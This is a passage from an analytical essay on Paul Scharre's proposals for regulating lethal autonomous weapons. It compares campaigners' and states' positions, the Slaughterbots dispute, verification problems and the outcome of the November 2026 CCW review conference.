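Scharre tried to make the full ban workable before he rejected it. He would have exempted defences that stay in one place or sit on a crewed vehicle, and prohibited robotic vehicles that could patrol and attack unsupervised. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy would have remained legal, because he reasoned that a military wants some sign of an enemy before it launches a weapon it cannot recover. Countries seemed unlikely to keep to even this version during a war. A drone that requires a person to approve each target would need only "a flip of the switch" or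 a software patch to attack without approval, and nobody looking at the wreckage could tell who had chosen the target.

The rules of the road address the worry about stability. A typical rule would be that robotic vehicles fire only if fired upon, and limit any return fire. Scharre expected such rules to collapse once a war began, but they are meant to keep a crisis from becoming a war. His 2024 examples were Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk drone in 2019 and the crash of an American Reaper in 2023, after a Russian fighter interfered with it over the Black Sea. People controlled both aircraft remotely and could decide how to respond, whereas a drone programmed to fire back would have done so. History gives this idea some support, since Scharre and Lamberth found that complicated rules last better in peacetime than in war.

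The principle of human judgment restates Scharre's view that a person must judge whether each attack is lawful. It would not determine which weapons are legal. Scharre defended it by comparing it to proportionality, which is useful even though it sets no number of acceptable deaths.

### Limits by place

In 2015 CNAS suggested keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, and people in the debate call a treaty of this kind a partition. Many supporters of a full ban reject a partition because they think it would never hold in combat. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that he agreed, which conflicts with CNAS's earlier suggestion. In the book he cited Schelling, who objected to a similar rule for nuclear war by asking how near a military base must be to a city before it counts as part of the city.

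The conflict arises partly because CNAS was describing how a careful state could use the weapons lawfully, while Scharre was asking which rules enemies would respect in a war. The 2015 statement also came from CNAS and did not carry his name. But CNAS presented the idea to delegates considering international rules and did not warn them that such restrictions had usually failed.

Geographic limits reappeared in 2024 as part of the principle of human judgment, which would limit the area, time and targets of each attack. The limits would apply at sea as well as in cities, so nobody would have to define where a city begins. But an enemy could hardly tell whether a missile was programmed to search for ten minutes or for an hour.

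### A ban on weapons that target people

A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cover weapons that find and attack people on their own. Weapons that hunt tanks or radars would stay legal, even if they killed the crew or anyone standing nearby. A small missile sent after a particular terrorist leader would also stay legal, because a person would have chosen the target. Scharre paraphrased the rule, "let machines target machines; let people target people," from John Canning, a US Navy engineer.

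Scharre gave several reasons why states might accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. No homing missile or automated defence in general use picks out people, so the treaty would need few exceptions. He also considered these weapons more frightening and more dangerous than those that target vehicles. The crew of a tank under attack by a faulty machine can climb out and run, but "a person can't stop being human." Combatants are also hard to recognise. In Afghanistan, Scharre often saw armed men who were only protecting their property from bandits. At the Carnegie Council, he described a similar problem with surrender. If a machine treats raised arms and a white cloth as surrender, some enemies will not know the signal, and others will give it and keep advancing.

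He also thought the military would lose little. Speed matters against a salvo of missiles, but massed infantry attacks have not overwhelmed a defended position since the invention of the machine gun, so the extra half-second a person needs to approve a shot from South Korea's border sentry gun makes little difference. Jammed communications also seemed a weak reason for autonomy, because early in a war militaries mostly want to hit radars, launchers, ships and aircraft.

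In May 2018 Scharre presented this case at the Carnegie Council without adopting it, telling the audience, "I'm not saying I'm taking this position." By 2024 he had moved closer to it. He wrote that the harm these weapons could do "far exceeds their military value", and criticised an American-led declaration on military AI for placing no meaningful restrictions on them. But he still wrote only that states "could choose to ban them".

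The weakest part of Scharre's argument is now his claim that autonomous weapons that target people have little military value. In the same article, he described how Russia and Ukraine send small drones against soldiers as well as vehicles, and how each side jams the other's links and hunts the operators. Autonomy would let these drones keep attacking when the link fails. In 2018 he thought this reason for autonomy hardly applied to human targets, and in 2024 he did not explain why the military value was still low. If it is no longer low, his own account of why bans fail applies to a ban on these weapons.

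The line between people and objects is also less clear than Canning's rule implies. Scharre mentioned on the podcast that an Israeli Harop drone, probably under human direction, had struck what he believed was a bus full of fighters in Nagorno-Karabakh. A weapon programmed to find buses would count as anti-vehicle, even though its purpose would be to kill the passengers.

Verification is difficult because the forbidden feature is software. Scharre and Lamberth considered four approaches to the general problem:

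- **Inspection.** Inspectors could examine a weapon's code, but its owner could update the software after they left.
- **Physical limits.** States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones, however simple. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned whole classes of missile instead of checking which ones carried nuclear warheads.
- **Observed behaviour.** States could watch how a system acts, which suits ships that meet at sea. It would reveal much less about a drone strike, where the question is who chose the target.
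- **Chips.** States could restrict specialised hardware, if the weapon needed it and few countries made it.

Only the ban on small armed drones would be easy for outsiders to check, but states would have to give up far more than under the rule it is meant to protect, including the remotely piloted drones on which both armies in Ukraine rely. Scharre and the computer scientist Stuart Russell hoped, more modestly, that factories mass-producing anti-personnel weapons would be hard to hide. Scharre accepted that terrorists could still build a few at home, but was not convinced that this would drive states to break the ban.

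A treaty of this kind might satisfy more people than the argument over a "ban" suggests. The Cipher Brief pointed out in 2017 that the difference between a ban and regulation is partly semantic, since campaigners would probably claim victory if states prohibited only some forms of autonomy. Such a treaty would not prevent a flash war between machines that attack other machines, so Scharre treated the rules of the road as a separate measure.

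### Recent statements

Scharre has continued to focus on the great powers, saying in the Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that the key question was whether the United States, Russia and China could agree on any constraints or rules. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he again raised the possibility of a flash war and called human control over warfare "absolutely essential" to a safe transition to more powerful AI.

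Scharre discussed fully autonomous weapons on CNN in August 2026, after the UN and the Red Cross had called for rules on them. According to CNAS's one-sentence summary, *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026), he spoke about the dangers of handing targeting over to machines and how the international community could prevent the worst outcomes. The summary does not mention a ban or any particular rule, so the 2024 article is still the best guide to what he thinks states should do.

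## How did campaigners and states respond, and where do the talks stand?

The campaigners and CNAS knew each other well. *Experts on the Future of Autonomous Weapons* introduces Horowitz and Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, as members of the same CNAS working group. CNAS asked both what progress they hoped the UN talks would make. In Geneva, the campaigners and CNAS disagreed about how soon states should start writing a treaty and what it should forbid.

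### Define first or negotiate first

On 13 April 2015, the first day of that year's meeting, Human Rights Watch told delegates that "only a comprehensive, preemptive prohibition" would be enough. It wanted a new Protocol VI to the CCW. Under its proposed timetable, states would set up a formal group that November, agree to negotiate at the end of 2016, and finish within one or two years. Four days later, CNAS advised delegates against "rushing to judgment".

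A July commentary from CNAS (2015) argued that states had to wait until they agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, because the notions discussed in Geneva were often incompatible. Human Rights Watch had already rejected that order, saying that in its experience negotiators always settle definitions last because deciding what a treaty includes and excludes is the hardest part of the bargain. Scharre later replied that drafters of the cluster munitions treaty could leave the definition until last because they all knew roughly what a cluster munition was.

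In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Eleven weeks after the adoption, states still could not agree to negotiate, so the lack of a definition cannot have been the only obstacle. The states' description resembles Scharre's 2015 definition, but the Pentagon's 2012 directive had already defined such weapons in much the same way, so the resemblance is not evidence that delegates took the description from CNAS.

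Human Rights Watch said that anyone who requires meaningful human control is already supporting a ban. Horowitz and Scharre's definition of meaningful human control contradicts this, because some autonomous weapons could meet it. On the Wednesday, Article 36 spoke in the same session in which CNAS set out its view of informed human decisions. According to Wareham, Article 36 described meaningful human control as guidance for prohibiting fully autonomous weapons, which "does not provide a framework for developing them".

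States were less united behind the phrase than either side hoped. Eighteen expressed interest in it during the opening debate, but France called it too vague, and India said its doubts had deepened. The United States preferred to talk about human judgment. China warned delegates not to assume that silent states were in favour. That warning also applies to CNAS's observation at the end of the week that no state had denied the need for some human control.

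Wareham records states responding directly to CNAS's work on only one subject, the opinion survey that Horowitz presented on the Thursday. Sierra Leone responded to the survey and worried that terrorists would obtain autonomous weapons. Russia supported the earlier comments on the survey. In these comments, neither state addressed CNAS's definitions or its advice about a ban.

### Judgment and blame

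Greece came closest to CNAS's recurring question of what the legal basis would be for prohibiting autonomous weapons if they could comply fully with international humanitarian law. Greece thought the central question was whether people should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and said it was uncomfortable with that prospect. The only legal principle it could identify was the Martens Clause, which appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Greece doubted that such a general principle could support new binding rules.

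Human Rights Watch relied on the same clause. It told the meeting that ethical considerations mattered far more here than humanitarian law, and that military lawyers had also called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary. Better software would not remove the ethical objection, so it is a real answer to CNAS.

Other objections depended more on the state of the technology. Germany predicted that machines would never be capable of following humanitarian law. Norway found it difficult to see how they could distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. CNAS could reply that nobody knows what future machines will be able to do. But Norway also objected that robots have no moral judgment and can't be held accountable, which more accurate sensors would not change.

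Human Rights Watch had recently released *Mind the Gap*, a report on accountability. It concluded that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel could all escape liability for unlawful deaths. Without meaningful human control, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone was criminally responsible, so victims would get no justice and the law would deter nobody.

Horowitz and Scharre had tried to meet this concern by requiring the person who uses the weapon to make an informed decision. Human Rights Watch's argument is therefore strongest against weapons that fail CNAS's own standard. A hard case remains when a well-tested weapon malfunctions and kills civilians although its commander was neither malicious nor careless. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell reported the usual reply, that the law on criminal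 intent and criminal negligence leaves no new gap in accountability. That reply does not resolve cases where nobody was negligent, though the same problem can arise when an ordinary missile goes astray.

Human Rights Watch argued that governments would also use these weapons for riot control, border control and other policing, where human rights law applies and the laws of war generally do not. CNAS had focused on commanders and attacks and hardly addressed policing.

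### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell, who had spoken on the same panel as Scharre on 13 April 2015, disagreed with him about a different danger. He had come to Geneva to warn that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

Russell argues that a weapon can be very small if it needs no person aboard or supervising it. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive. Factories could make such weapons cheaply, and in a scenario Russell calls speculative, a shipping container could hold a million of them. An attacker could launch them all at once because nobody has to supervise each one. The attacker could also choose the victims, for instance all the men in a city between certain ages, and increase the killing gradually without crossing an obvious threshold.

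In 2017 Russell turned this argument into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, with money from the Future of Life Institute. In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows off a tiny killer drone, and unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. The film premiered at the CCW meeting that November. Russia's ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

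Scharre did not share the ambassador's doubts about the technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the core of his case. He thought the film depended on four assumptions, which ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful":

- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
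- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre wrote that the American government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban would come too late to keep the basic technology from terrorists, because anyone could already turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon.

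After Russell and his colleagues replied point by point, Scharre wrote in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will react. Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker. In the same article, Scharre said he expected larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but thought non-state groups were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction. The drones in Syria followed satellite navigation to a preset target, according to War on the Rocks, so they were not autonomous weapons by Scharre's definition.

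Scharre argues persuasively that no treaty can prevent homemade weapons. His point about defences is weaker, because chicken wire may protect a window but does little for people in a street, and a defender would have to protect everyone a swarm might attack. The dispute then depends on whether governments would build the weapons by the million. If they would, a treaty might prevent the worst attacks by stopping the factories, even though it could not stop a few people with modified hobby drones.

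In late 2019 Russell discussed a treaty of that kind with supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at the Boston house of the physicist Max Tegmark. The group considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for the weapons. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. A minimum size would outlaw swarms of small anti-personnel weapons but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but he feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly push against the limit.

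He had also come to think that campaigners made a strategic mistake by focusing on accidental harm to civilians. Scharre made a similar criticism in 2018, complaining that nobody had shown the major powers why a ban would serve their interests. Such an appeal to self-interest may be necessary, but Russell had tried it in 2015 and failed to persuade the governments he was aiming at. By his account, his talk made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military superiority.

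### Four positions compared

By November 2026 the main proposals differed on what to prohibit, what to regulate, and whether the resulting rules should bind states. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the review conference, summarises the American and Red Cross papers.

| | Prohibited | Regulated | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2024 | Possibly, autonomous weapons that target people | Other uses, through rules of the road and limits on each attack | A ban would be; the principle of human judgment could be a rule or a declaration |
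| The Campaign, 2015 | All fully autonomous weapons | No separate category, since it held that requiring human control has the same result as a ban | Yes, as a new protocol |
| Red Cross, 2026 | Autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and those that target people | All other autonomous weapons | Yes, as a treaty |
| United States, 2026 | Nothing new | The application of existing law | No |

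The Red Cross takes a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It wants to ban weapons that target people, a ban Scharre lists only as an option states could choose. The Red Cross would also prohibit unpredictable weapons, whatever their target. This could help address Scharre's fear of a flash war between machines, but a weapon that behaves predictably in tests may still behave differently when it meets an enemy's unknown software.

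In a 4 November paper, the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy used properly can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Scharre's criticism of the earlier American-led declaration suggests he would go further than the US government, his former employer.

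### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown since 2015, when a handful of states wanted a ban. In an August briefing, the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW members (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

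The expert group gave negotiators a report to work from. It told states to keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to limit their targets, duration and area, and to make it possible to stop them where feasible. It also called for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. But the Red Cross complained that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions and had mostly restated general law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not in the final text.

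When the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year, while a second proposal allowed until 2028. Midweek, the Campaign announced its count in the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

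*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates such rules, and his account of the closed sessions rests partly on what delegates told him. Russia had blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the key words of the 2028 proposal were all in dispute, and on Friday a "framework protocol" appeared that nobody seemed able to explain. The draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three.

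The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the adopted document, the expert group will write a text on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it, without prejudging the text's legal nature. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It must report to the members' meeting in 2028 and recommend whether they should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

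This goes a little further than the previous mandate, under which the group only assembled elements for an instrument. The treaty's supporters got their 2028 deadline. The Americans had wanted until the end of 2029 for a first version, but they did get the ten days a year they had proposed. Neither side got what it wanted on legal force. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, and in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it was "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

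Scharre correctly predicted in 2018 that a full ban would almost certainly not pass in the CCW. But the conference offers little support for his belief that a narrower ban may be feasible. Russia would not accept even a general reference to prohibitions, which could have covered a ban limited to weapons that target people.

Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW. They could use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or start separate negotiations, as states did for landmines. Either route could produce a stronger text, though it would bind only the states that joined. Japan argued the opposite in a 2024 submission to the UN, asking for effective rules rather than legally binding ones and for the participation of states with advanced technology.

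### Use in war

In 2018 Scharre thought campaigners were at a disadvantage because the victims of autonomous weapons were still hypothetical. The Carnegie Council's summary of his talk there that May described the technology for a fully autonomous combat drone as "not there yet".

The first prominent report of such use was about Libya. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters there in 2020. He takes this as proof that fully autonomous weapons exist. It is unclear from the quoted words whether anyone died, and "remotely" leaves some doubt about what the operators were doing.

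By November 2026 Reuters was reporting alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News was more cautious. It said activists claimed that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances, and it added that such drones had not been widely rolled out. Neither story identifies anyone in Ukraine whom a drone killed without a person choosing the target. Both stories are good evidence that the weapons have reached the battlefield, but not of how many people the weapons have killed.

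Scharre's remark therefore no longer describes the weapons accurately, but campaigners still lack the kind of evidence they had against landmines. A mine's victim can show what caused the injury, whereas the wreckage from a drone strike, as Scharre pointed out, does not show whether a person or the software chose the target.
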